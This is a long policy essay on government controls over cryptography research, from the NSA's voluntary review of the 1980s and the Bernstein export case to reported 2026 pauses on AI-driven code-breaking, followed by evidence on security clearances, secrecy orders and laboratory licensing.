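Inman wanted a law letting the NSA review papers before publication. The American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up a group of academics and an NSA lawyer to look for a compromise. In February 1981, the group recommended a voluntary system instead. Cryptographers would send their manuscripts to the agency, which would promptly tell them whether it objected and explain why as far as it could. An advisory committee could consider disputes, but authors could publish regardless of its decision. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought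 even voluntary restraint was unnecessary.

Many researchers took part, although some sent their papers to the agency and to colleagues on the same day. The agency seldom asked for changes. It got early notice of new work and a chance to persuade authors, and it avoided a court case that it might have lost.

The scheme depended on the goodwill of everyone who had a copy of the paper. In 1989, Xerox submitted for review a paper that described two fast new ciphers. Its author was Ralph Merkle, one of the students for whom Hellman had spoken at Cornell. The NSA asked Xerox not to publish the paper, and Xerox agreed. But one of the paper's reviewers had given a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer and civil liberties activist, who posted it on an internet discussion group. Merkle presented the ciphers at a conference the following year. Nobody formally abolished voluntary review, but it mattered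 less as the field grew and spread to other countries.

The Army had already shown how badly compulsion worked on foreigners. Shamir had moved back to Israel, where he, Uriel Feige and Amos Fiat found a way for people to prove their identity to a computer without revealing the secret number that identifies them. They applied for an American patent, and in January 1987 the Patent Office imposed a secrecy order at the Army's request. The order forbade them to discuss the invention and required them to warn Americans who already knew about it. But they were Israelis, had done the work in Israel, and had already lectured on it abroad. After researchers protested, the government withdrew the order within weeks. The NSA reportedly helped get it lifted, perhaps because it needed cryptographers to keep sending in their papers.

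### Export licences and *Bernstein*

By the 1990s, ordinary companies wanted to put encryption into software, and the government relied on export licences to control them. The State Department kept encryption programs on its munitions list, alongside missiles, and took advice from the NSA. From 1992, companies could fairly easily export programs with keys of up to 40 bits, which allow about a trillion possible keys. Several companies found it simpler to sell this weak version everywhere. In 1997, a graduate student, Ian Goldberg, used about 250 networked computers to find a 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

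The government also tried to shape the technology directly. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026), published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, describes the Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration proposed in 1993. The chip would have encrypted communications while government agencies held spare keys for authorised use. Technology companies objected, and the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in the design. The administration eventually gave up on the chip.

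Export licensing lasted longer, but it did not stop strong encryption from spreading abroad. In 1991, Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program with strong encryption, and copies quickly reached other countries over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. Printed books did not need a licence, so MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, which anyone abroad could scan to rebuild the program.

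Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle while he was a graduate student in mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley. In 1992, he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish a paper about it and the source code, and officials said yes. In 1995, he sued to challenge the licensing requirement. The department then conceded that he could publish the paper without a licence, but it still required one for the code.

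In 1996, Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled that source code is speech because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another. Later that year, she ruled that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. An appeals court agreed in May 1999 by two votes to one. Applying the *Freedman* rules, the majority objected that officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export would harm national security, that appeals had no firm deadline, and that applicants could not go to court.

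*Bernstein* is nevertheless a weaker precedent than its reputation suggests. The appeals court withdrew the decision later in 1999 so that a larger panel of judges could rehear the case. The Commerce Department had taken over most encryption licensing in 1996, and in January 2000, before the rehearing could take place, it let people publish source code on the internet if they notified the government. The larger panel sent the case back, and in 2003 a judge dismissed what remained because the government said it did not intend to prosecute Bernstein. Another appeals court ruled in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code but did not decide whether the licences were lawful.

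The government relaxed the rules for commercial reasons too. Foreign companies were selling strong encryption, so the rules cost American companies sales without keeping the technology from other countries. For most of the 1990s, the licences probably slowed the spread of strong encryption in popular products, which helped the NSA read foreign messages. They did much less to stop researchers from inventing and publishing new ciphers.

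### What the AI companies found in 2026

The earlier disputes were mostly about people making codes stronger, while the current one is about AI models that find weaknesses in codes billions of people already use.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that talks between the government and the companies began in the summer of 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that evaluates AI models, that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work, and the administration asked the companies to pause.

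The public learned about this in fragments. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on some of the new "post-quantum" codes, designed to withstand future quantum computers. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that independent cryptographers thought the attack impractical. Two days later, the NSA called for a faster move to post-quantum encryption because of what AI companies had told it privately, and eight large technology companies endorsed the call. The same day, the NSA and two other government bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply that week.

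On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic tried to calm people with a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses had always existed, did not affect the government's post-quantum standards, and posed no immediate threat to the public. They were also unrelated to Anthropic's announcement of 30 November. The companies did not name the vulnerable systems. Grubbs (2026), a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, notes in the essay *Un cri de cœur chiffré* that the New York Times identified elliptic-curve cryptography as one area of concern on 7 December. Web browsers use it to set up secure connections.

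The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They also planned to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. But they defended the research itself, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They cited the computer scientist and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser, who had argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

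### The pauses and the proposed rules

On 6 December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Reuters cited two anonymous sources, according to Geo News' version of the story, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Anthropic had been "in a holding pattern" since October, one source said, and Google had brought its work almost to a standstill in November. The Information, a technology news site, had already reported a recent pause at OpenAI.

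Accounts differ on how complete the pauses were. VandeHei, writing the same day, said it was unclear whether every company had complied. Grubbs cites a Financial Times report of 4 December that the NSA had asked the companies to confine further work to small teams cooperating with the agency. If that is right, some of the research may have continued out of public view, with the NSA monitoring it.

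The NSA had also shown the companies proposed rules. Reuters's sources described three:

- People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant findings from AI-backed code-breaking.
- Companies would limit the ability of their commercial users to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

Reuters could not determine whether the government meant these as formal requirements, how it would impose them, which agency would enforce them, or how widely they would apply. It also could not find out how the NSA would enforce a clearance requirement. It noted that the government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science.

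Other reports used stronger language. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) said the NSA had "directed" the companies to limit their research, and that it was unclear what legal authority the agency had to do so.

### Who supports the restrictions, and who objects

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the government's role in a podcast released on the day of the Reuters report. He called research into code-breaking a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide how companies do it and "who sees what when". He treated encryption as something of a special case because the government has a strong interest in it, so his remarks do not commit him to supporting similar control over other AI research.

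According to Grubbs, Microsoft president Brad Smith suggested on 8 December that the government might reserve certain dangerous AI capabilities, including the ability to break encryption, for public institutions and national laboratories.

Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that the NSA's plan would fail because foreign AI companies would do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. History supports him on published theory, since outsiders independently discovered public-key cryptography and differential cryptanalysis. But IBM kept differential cryptanalysis out of the literature for about 16 years, and even a delay of months could be valuable if websites and banks used it to replace vulnerable codes. The NSA's case for secrecy is therefore strongest if the pause is temporary and they replace those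 codes quickly.

How long American companies could stay ahead is uncertain. One of Reuters's sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that by some estimates China's AI models were about 90 days behind American ones. If that estimate also holds for code-breaking, a pause of three or four months could erase the American lead. But a company that is close behind on general tests may be further behind in one specialised kind of mathematics.

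Soghoian also distrusts the NSA itself, because it both protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, quotes him saying "you never know whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots". An agency that sees every new weakness first could warn the public or quietly exploit it. Castro gives a reason to worry about the second possibility. Documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 exposed the NSA's secret influence over Dual_EC_DRBG, a government standard for generating cryptographic keys, which the standards agency later withdrew. In this case, however, the NSA publicly urged people on 2 December to replace vulnerable encryption, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to keep exploiting it for long.

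Foreign cryptographers would lose most from a clearance rule. American AI companies employ experts from all over the world, and according to Reuters the companies would have to seek exemptions or restrict key research to American staff. One source said that some non-American cryptographers might be forbidden to read their own work because it had been classified. A non-citizen with a rare skill can sometimes get limited authorisation to see classified American information, but the rules for contractors exclude information on communications security, which a cryptographer would probably need.

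Academic cryptographers had trouble before the government imposed any rule. On 8 December, Anthropic changed its usage policy to forbid using Claude, its AI model, to develop new ways to break widely used cryptography (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic bans Claude from developing new ways to break encryption*). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, said that its safeguards needed to keep pace with AI's rapid improvement in mathematics and cryptography (TechSpot, *Anthropic bans Claude from developing new ways to crack encryption*).

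The ban covers attacks on post-quantum codes as well as on today's standards, and applies even to customers Anthropic has vetted for security work. Anthropic expected it to affect fewer than 0.006 percent of sessions on Opus, one of its Claude models. Cryptographers are a tiny share of users, so the ban could still affect a large share of their sessions. The company acknowledged that the safeguards might block legitimate work, including designing new codes and research in number theory.

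Grubbs says colleagues were already finding that AI models refused to help with ordinary academic research, sometimes on tasks the same models would have done a few weeks earlier. He worries that engineers will lose a valuable tool just when they need it to replace the weak codes. He also expects large companies to negotiate exceptions while start-ups and independent researchers go without, and some academics to move abroad or take secret jobs at AI companies. He made these predictions within days of the announcements. The one about engineers is the easiest to check, since they will soon know whether the models still help them.

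The NSA replied on 8 December that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026). It said it was working with AI companies to defend them against foreign spies who were "actively targeting" their technology and people, while advancing research that improves national security. In the passages quoted, the agency neither denied asking for the pauses nor said whether it still wanted clearances. Its statement could be true of AI as a whole even if the companies had paused their code-breaking research.

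### Requests, security rules and regulation

The NSA's proposals could take very different legal forms, and the reports do not establish which the agency has in mind.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | What it would be if compulsory | Authority needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing research | Request | Regulation | A new statute |
| Clearances | Draft rule of unknown legal force | A security rule for government projects; regulation for a company's own research | Existing powers for government projects; a new statute for private research |
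| A first look at findings | Draft rule of unknown legal force | A security rule if it is a contract term; otherwise regulation | A contract, or a statute that requires reports |
| Limits on commercial users | Company policy at Anthropic; draft rule for the industry | Regulation | A new statute, though export rules might cover some foreign users |
| Reserving code-breaking AI for the government | Suggestion by Microsoft's president | Regulation | A new statute, as for nuclear weapons |

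The pause needs no legal authority as long as the companies can refuse, but it is less clear that they can. VandeHei reports that the NSA scrutinises unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several, so the companies have reason to keep officials happy. If an official had threatened to hold up a model unless a company stopped its research, a court might treat the request as coercion, as the Supreme Court did with the Rhode Island book commission's requests. No report describes such a threat, and a company that agrees with the government, as Altman says he does, is unlikely to sue.

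The NSA could introduce some clearances immediately. If it shared its secret knowledge of elliptic curves with a team at Google, or hired the team under a classified contract, it could require every member to have a clearance. The small cooperating teams in the Financial Times report might work this way. The contract might also let the government classify what the team discovered, which would be an ordinary security rule.

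A rule requiring a clearance for anyone in the AI industry who does sensitive cryptography would make the clearance work like a licence to do mathematics. It would also bind companies that had never asked the government for anything. The NSA sets security standards for the government's own most sensitive systems, but it has no general power to regulate private research. Congress has not passed an equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act for cryptography, so discoveries in the field are not automatically classified, and officials could not classify a company's own finding.

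Government lawyers might try to get around this with the statute that makes it a crime to disclose classified information about codes. It defines such information as anything an agency has "specifically designated" for restricted distribution on national security grounds, and the definition includes no requirement that the government own it. The statute covers information about American government ciphers, some of which use elliptic curves, so officials could try designating a company's finding about those curves and warning its staff not to repeat it. That would stretch a 1950 law written to protect the government's own secrets, and a judge would probably want clearer wording before applying it to private mathematics. Even if it worked, it would restrict only what researchers could tell others, and they could continue the research.

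A first look could be much like the voluntary review of 1981 if companies told the NSA about their findings and then decided for themselves what to publish. A binding duty to report would be regulation. Officials might claim they already have the power to impose it, because the Biden administration relied on the Korean War-era Defense Production Act when it required reports on the largest AI models in 2023. Congress could remove the doubt by passing a reporting law. A power to stop publication after the first look would be much harder to defend, because it would have to meet the constitutional tests for prior restraint. The 1981 system avoided that problem by leaving the final decision to the author.

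Anthropic can limit what its customers do with Claude through its terms of service, without government help. But those terms do not bind users of other companies' models, or people who run downloaded models themselves. A legal limit on every company would need a statute. It would also raise the question that *Bernstein* left open, because some of what the models produce for cryptographers is source code and mathematical argument.

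The government's best existing tool may be the export controls it used in the 1990s. Commerce Department rules still cover products designed to break encryption and the technology for developing them. Published research is exempt, but OpenAI and Anthropic are withholding their methods from publication, so the exemption may not apply. A broad exception now lets American companies share encryption technology with their foreign employees. The department could narrow that exception without a new law, and then require a company to get a licence before showing an unpublished attack to a French cryptographer in San Francisco. Lawyers could dispute whether a mathematical proof counts as technology under the rules. The change could help keep the work from foreign governments, but it could not impose the pause the NSA has asked for, because American citizens would still be free to continue the research.

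## Do clearances and secrecy work, and what do they cost science?

Secrecy can keep an invention out of public view for years, but it also holds back people who would have built on it. It is much harder to tell how well clearances stop spies, because most publicly known cases are failures and the government tracks the speed of vetting much more closely than its quality.

### Fuchs and Ivins

Klaus Fuchs was probably the most damaging spy ever to work in secret science. He was a German physicist who joined the Communist Party as a student and fled to Britain in 1933. MI5, the British security service, had a report that he was a communist, but it came from the Nazi authorities, and the British bomb project badly needed theorists. MI5 let him join in 1941. When Britain sent him to the United States in 1943, the Americans relied on British assurances instead of investigating him themselves.

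Fuchs had been passing secrets to the Soviet Union since 1941. At Los Alamos he worked on the plutonium bomb, and in June 1945, a month before the first test, he gave his courier a detailed description of the bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was a close copy. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet programme a year or two. Codebreakers identified Fuchs from Soviet messages in 1949, eight years after he started spying.

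A rule against hiring anyone with communist ties would have kept Fuchs out, but it would probably also have kept out Oppenheimer, whom the project could not spare. The need-to-know rule could not have protected the design from Fuchs, because his job was to help calculate how the bomb's core would implode.

Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, held a Secret clearance. The FBI concluded in 2010 that he alone had sent the anthrax letters of 2001. He had killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. A scientific panel that reviewed the FBI's laboratory work found in 2011 that the science alone could not prove where the spores came from.

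If the FBI was right, the vetting failed badly. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts later read Ivins's medical records and found a history of mental illness that began before the Army hired him and should have kept him from holding a clearance. The records were available, but nobody in the Army had pursued them. The FBI background check that Congress introduced after the letters didn't remove him either, and he kept working with anthrax until late 2007. He apparently had no conviction or commitment to a mental institution that would have disqualified him. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, explains that the case strongly influenced later rules requiring laboratories to judge whether staff are suitable to handle the most dangerous agents.

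### Why lists of failures mislead

It is easy to list cleared people who turned out to be spies. Katherine Herbig, a researcher working for the Defense Department, counted 209 Americans involved in espionage between 1947 and 2015. But nobody can count the spies whom the clearance system kept out. American files have no record of a spy who decides not to apply because of the questionnaire, and an applicant whom officials reject for hiding a foreign bank account may have been a spy or merely embarrassed.

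Some vetting failures also go undetected. If codebreakers had not decrypted the Soviet messages, Fuchs might have retired as a respected British physicist. So the known cases cannot show even how often vetting fails.

Those 209 people are a small fraction of the millions who have held clearances, but that doesn't show that the system works well. The low rate could mean that vetting keeps spies out, or that very few people want to spy in the first place. To find out which, researchers would need a group of people who had access to secrets without vetting, and governments understandably don't create one.

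The government could learn more than it does about how well the clearance system works. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the system. *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a Government Accountability Office report, found that ODNI checks whether agencies meet their deadlines but does not assess progress on other performance goals or long-term outcomes. An agency could therefore vet people quickly but badly and still appear to perform well.

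Vetting also does little good if nobody acts on the results. In September 2026, the Homeland Security Department's inspector general reported that dozens of federal immigration service employees had stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns (Newhouse, 2026). The department disputed this, saying it was wrong to suggest that the employees had held national security positions for years without appropriate vetting.

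### Polygraphs and the arithmetic of rare spies

Scientists have studied the polygraph more than any other part of vetting. It records breathing, sweating, pulse and blood pressure while an examiner asks questions, on the theory that lying changes them. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the research for the Energy Department and called the evidence "scanty and scientifically weak". It accepted that the test can distinguish liars from truthful people better than chance when the examiner asks about a specific event, such as a theft. Screening is harder because the examiner does not know whether there is anything to find.

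The bigger problem is that spies are rare. The report imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a test slightly more accurate than the typical study had found:

- If examiners set the test to catch eight of the ten spies, about 1,600 innocent people also fail. Only one in 200 of those who fail is a spy.
- If they set it so that only about 40 innocent people fail, they catch two spies and miss eight.

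No polygraph setting avoids this trade-off. The National Research Council also thought the studies overestimated how accurate the test is in practice. It concluded that polygraphs were too inaccurate to rely on for screening federal employees.

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed polygraphs in 1986 and 1991 while selling secrets to Moscow. Defenders of the polygraph say it frightens some people into confessing and deters others from applying, which may well be true. But it can do both without detecting lies, as long as people believe it works, and officials who believe in it too may scrutinize someone who passes less closely.

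The Energy Department eventually acted on the criticism. It ended polygraph screening that had no specific cause in October 2006, after Congress had told it to take the report into account, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009).

The same arithmetic applies to questionnaires and database searches. Many people have debts or foreign relatives and very few are spies, so nearly everyone with one of these warning signs is harmless. Adjudicators can do better than a polygraph by combining many kinds of evidence, but the government publishes no error rates that would show how much better.

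### The theft of the vetting files

To decide whom to trust, the government collects the information that a foreign intelligence service would want. In 2015, the Office of Personnel Management, which then handled most background investigations, disclosed that hackers had stolen information from those investigations on 21.5 million people. Most had applied for a clearance or a government job, but 1.8 million were spouses, partners and others who had never applied for anything. The hackers also took 5.6 million people's fingerprints.

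American officials blamed China, which denied that its government was responsible. The forms listed relatives abroad, debts, drug use and psychiatric treatment, so a foreign government could use them to choose whom to bribe or blackmail. It could also compare the fingerprints with those of travellers using false names. People cannot change their fingerprints or family details after a breach, as they can a password.

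The hackers got in with a contractor's stolen login, so they did not need a cleared accomplice. The agency did not yet require a second proof of identity for all remote access, and its inspector general had warned about weak computer security for years. The episode is poor evidence about whether vetting picks trustworthy people, but it shows that vetting creates risks of its own and that clearing staff does not replace securing the computers they use.

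### Wartime secrecy orders

The best evidence on how secrecy affects invention comes from the Second World War. The Patent Office imposed secrecy orders on more than 11,000 applications, in fields such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. At the end of November 1945, it lifted nearly all the remaining orders at once. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, the economist Daniel Gross (2022) used this sudden end to measure the orders' effects.

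Officials had picked out the more important inventions for secrecy, and other inventors eventually cited those patents over 50 percent more often than typical patents of the same kind and year. A simple comparison of secret and open patents would therefore have been misleading, so he compared inventions that had been secret for a long time with ones that had been secret only briefly. A secret application from 1940 could wait five years for the orders to end, while one from 1945 might wait a few months. For each year, he measured how secret patents fared against open ones in the same field, and then how that gap changed between 1940 and 1945.

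Among companies without wartime research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940. Because the Patent Office did not print citations until 1947, Gross also analysed new technical words in patent titles and found a similar pattern. Patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open did not show this pattern, which suggests that secrecy caused the difference.

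The loss seems to have been temporary. The difference showed up mainly in patents that other inventors filed three or four years after the original, and then faded. Gross describes this as a missing generation of inventions rather than a permanently forgotten line of research.

Companies that had received many secrecy orders in a field were more likely to stop patenting in it, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest for small companies and those with no government research contract. These companies may have stopped inventing there, or kept inventing and held the results as trade secrets. Gross thinks they more likely stopped inventing, because large companies would have found it easier to switch to trade secrets, yet small ones reacted more.

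The orders also kept products off the market. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for chemical terms that had first appeared in wartime patents. About 10 percent of the terms from ordinary patents turned up, but almost none from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions. By 1949, there was no significant difference between the two groups.

The orders seem to have achieved their purpose. Words from secret patents were no more common than other new words in books and other patents until 1945, when their use jumped. This is unusually good evidence that secrecy works, but inventors were also working under ordinary military secrecy, so the patent orders cannot explain the whole effect. Gross also measured only what appeared in print, which would not reveal spying such as Fuchs's passing of the plutonium bomb design to the Soviet Union.

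Companies with wartime research contracts showed no measurable loss of follow-on invention. They could get permission to share secret work with other suppliers, and the government was their customer. This suggests that secrecy does the least harm inside a government programme and the most to independent inventors, who have nobody to sell to while the secrecy lasts.

Secrecy orders are much rarer in peacetime. The Patent Office imposed about one for every 25 patents filed during the war, compared with roughly one for every 5,000 between 2005 and 2015. But each order may be just as harmful. In *Do Patents Enable Disclosure?*, Gaétan de Rassenfosse and colleagues matched each invention kept secret under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 with similar inventions that stayed open. The secret ones led to much less follow-on work, even after officials lifted the orders. Matching is weaker evidence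 than the sudden end to secrecy that Gross studied, because officials may have noticed something about the secret inventions that the researchers could not see, but both methods point to the same kind of loss.

### Anthrax and Ebola research after 2002

In 2010, Dias and colleagues published a study of whether the select agent laws that Congress passed after the 2001 attacks had damaged research on anthrax and Ebola. They counted papers, authors and federal grants before and after 2002, and used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium that the rules do not cover, as a comparison. Morse reports their figures on how many research papers each million dollars of funding produced:

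| Organism | Covered by the rules? | Before 2002 | After 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | Yes | 17 | 3 |
| Ebola | Yes | 14 | 6 |
| *Klebsiella* | No | 26 | 17 |

Dias and colleagues concluded that select agent research had become two to five times as expensive. But papers on *Klebsiella*, which is not a select agent, also became about one and a half times as expensive, and the rules cannot explain that increase. After adjusting for it, research became nearly four times as expensive for anthrax but only about one and a half times as expensive for Ebola.

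Even those increases may not be due to the rules. Morse, who worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and had helped design the original rules, points out that the study did not account for changes in the kind of research being done. Animal experiments in high-containment laboratories cost far more than work with a Petri dish, and universities were charging more of scientists' salaries to grants. The government also sharply increased biodefence funding after 2001, and a field whose budget grows that fast will probably produce fewer papers per dollar for a while.

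In other respects, the field grew. Scientists published more papers each year on both anthrax and Ebola, and more institutions took part. New researchers joined, although many soon left. Collaboration with foreign scientists increased for Ebola but fell for anthrax research that did not use live, virulent bacteria. That is odd if the rules caused the drop, because they restrict work with live, virulent bacteria the most.

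Scientists complained about the select agent rules but mostly did not want to abolish them. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, about 40 percent of select agent researchers said they had spent research money on security upgrades, and over 20 percent said the rules affected their ability to collaborate. In a later survey, 93.4 percent agreed that the government should regulate these agents.

### How many people hold clearances, and how long they wait

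In October 2019, 4,243,937 people were eligible to see classified information, according to ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020). Nearly 1.3 million of them did not have access at the time. Many of these were in the armed forces and were kept eligible in case they needed access at short notice. GAO gives a total of about 5.4 million for October 2022, but that includes people eligible for sensitive jobs as well as those eligible to see classified information.

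The physicist who wanted to work on Navy sonar would now wait about six and a half months for a Secret clearance. In 2026, the trade site ClearanceJobs reported that a first Secret clearance in the defence industry took an average of 197 days, and a first Top Secret clearance took 243. For a Secret clearance, investigators took 59 days and adjudicators then took another 117 to decide.

Roughly 80 percent of people going through vetting of all kinds can start work after a preliminary check, before full vetting is finished, according to an official estimate based on data from only about half of agencies. This helps an agency fill an office job, but someone hired to analyse secret data may have little to do until their clearance is granted.

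Investigations have recently become faster. High-risk investigations, which include those for Top Secret clearances, took an average of 82 days from April to June 2026, down from 108 the quarter before. The target is 45 days. These figures come from the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) by the Performance Accountability Council, which is in charge of reforming vetting.

The backlog has started to grow again. The same report puts it at 121,000 investigations, up from 101,000 a quarter earlier but far below the 259,000 of 2024. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) gives more than 152,000 for the same quarter and does not explain the difference. It attributes much of the increase to follow-up investigations of alerts from continuous monitoring, which tripled to 27,000 in three months. More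 monitoring therefore adds to the workload of the people who also investigate new applicants.

Older figures are even less reliable. GAO checked 305 statistics from seven agencies for one quarter of 2024 and found that 63 percent were inaccurate or incomplete. From 2020 to 2024, much of the government's reporting to Congress and the public understated how long clearances took.

### The Moynihan Commission

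In 1997, a bipartisan commission created by Congress and led by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan reported on how much the government kept secret. In the foreword, Moynihan argued that secrecy is a form of regulation that differs from other kinds because "the public cannot know the extent or the content of the regulation". A company can argue that a pollution rule is too strict because it can read the rule, but people outside the government cannot argue for opening a particular document if they don't know it exists.

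The commission found that officials classified too much and kept it secret for too long. In 1995 they marked nearly 400,000 items Top Secret. The members concluded unanimously that this excess hid policy from voters and weakened protection for important secrets, because people stop respecting a stamp they see on trivial documents. Justice Stewart had written "when everything is classified, then nothing is classified" to make the same point in the Pentagon Papers case.

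Moynihan's favourite example was the decrypted Soviet messages that exposed Fuchs. The Soviet Union learned of the code-breaking from its spies by the late 1940s, but the American government kept the messages secret until 1995. As a result, Americans spent decades arguing about Soviet espionage without the best evidence.

The commission's main proposal was a law requiring officials to weigh the public benefit of disclosure before classifying anything. Information would be declassified after ten years unless an agency specifically renewed its classification, and after 30 years unless release would cause demonstrable harm.

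Congress has never passed such a law, although some of the smaller proposals have become policy. It set up an advisory board on declassification in 2000 and passed an act against over-classification in 2010. President Obama's 2009 order added the rule on significant doubt and created a national declassification centre.

These changes have not obviously reduced the amount of secrecy. Agencies reported about 3.6 million classification decisions of all kinds in 1995 and 49 million in 2017, though email and changes in how agencies count explain part of the increase. The incentives that worried the commission have hardly changed, since an official may lose a career for releasing a real secret but seldom faces consequences for classifying a harmless memo.

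### Does licensing do better?

One clear advantage of licensing is that the government knows who is doing the work. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a microbiologist with ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a commercial supplier, using a false letterhead to pass off his Ohio home as a laboratory. Morse explains that no law stopped him from owning plague, so he eventually pleaded guilty to wire fraud. Congress responded in 1996 by regulating transfers of such germs. When the anthrax letters arrived in 2001, the FBI asked for a list of laboratories that held anthrax bacteria. The list was incomplete because laboratories that had not recently shipped or received the bacteria did not have to register. Congress closed that gap the next year.

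Laboratories filed 727 reports of lost or released select agents between 2004 and 2010. None involved a theft, and the FBI concluded that the one sample confirmed as lost had been destroyed at a shipping company. This is encouraging, but as with the evidence on clearances, nobody kept comparable records before the rules. A thief could also take a few cells, grow a culture from them, and leave the original in the freezer, where it would pass an inventory check. Many of these germs also occur in nature, so a skilled microbiologist could collect them without going near a registered laboratory.

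Licensing officials can be fooled too. In 2007, congressional investigators set up a company that existed only on paper and got a licence for radioactive material from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 28 days. They altered a copy of the licence to remove its quantity limit, and suppliers agreed to sell them the material. The Commission tightened its procedures, but in a similar test reported in 2016, one of the investigators' three attempts succeeded.

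Inspectors can miss mistakes for years. In 2015, the Army discovered that its Dugway Proving Ground in Utah had been sending out live anthrax it believed it had killed. The shipments had gone on for more than a decade and reached nearly 200 laboratories, even though Dugway was registered and inspected.

Neither clearances nor regulation deals well with a trusted insider. Fuchs's job required him to see the bomb design, and Ivins's required him to handle anthrax. Both systems also rely on what applicants say about themselves, and both are hardest on small organisations, which have fewer staff to fill in forms and less money to survive a delay.

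Licensing is particularly weak against spies. An inspector checking a reactor's shielding will not notice an engineer copying files, and a licence holder can meet every safety condition while a foreign government reads its email. A regulator that publishes its reasons may also help attackers, a concern that led the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to remove many documents from its website after September 2001. Classification and clearances are imperfect, but they do address the theft of knowledge.

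Secrecy's typical failure is that outsiders cannot see when the work is dangerous. In December 1949, the plant at Hanford, Washington, which made plutonium for bombs, deliberately released radioactive iodine into the air, partly to test methods of detecting Soviet plants. It released several hundred times as much radioactive iodine as the Three Mile Island reactor accident did in 1979. People living downwind did not find out until 1986. The staff had clearances and kept the release secret, but no independent inspector had the power to object.

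In 1988, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent agency whose cleared staff can enter nuclear weapons plants, read secret documents and publish recommendations. The board cannot shut a plant down or fine anyone. The energy secretary can reject its advice but must explain why in public.

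## What controls already apply to frontier AI companies?

As of early December 2026, no general American law requires a clearance or any other official approval to build an AI model with private money. Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, must obey state safety laws. Since June 2026 they have also faced a federal review of new models, whose detailed terms the government keeps secret. The companies decide whom to trust with most of their research.

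| Control | Whom it binds | Are the terms public? | Can a company appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State safety laws | The largest developers, whoever pays for their work | Yes | Yes, in court |
| Federal review before release | Companies that agree to take part | The executive order is, but the detailed framework is not | The order creates no right to |
| Export-control letter of 12 June | Anthropic | In part | Within the Commerce Department, with little review in court |
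| Request to limit GPT-5.6 | Nobody, legally | No | There was no order to appeal against |
| Clearances | Companies with classified contracts, and their staff on that work | Mostly | Within the executive branch |
| Company vetting | The company's own staff | Mostly not | Does not arise, though staff can use employment law |

### State safety laws

California's Senate Bill 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, meaning risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. It must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model.

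California law gives a company 15 days to report a serious safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious risks. The state's attorney general can sue a company for up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that the law applies the same $500 million revenue threshold and also requires developers to publish safety frameworks, but gives them only 72 hours to report critical incidents. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

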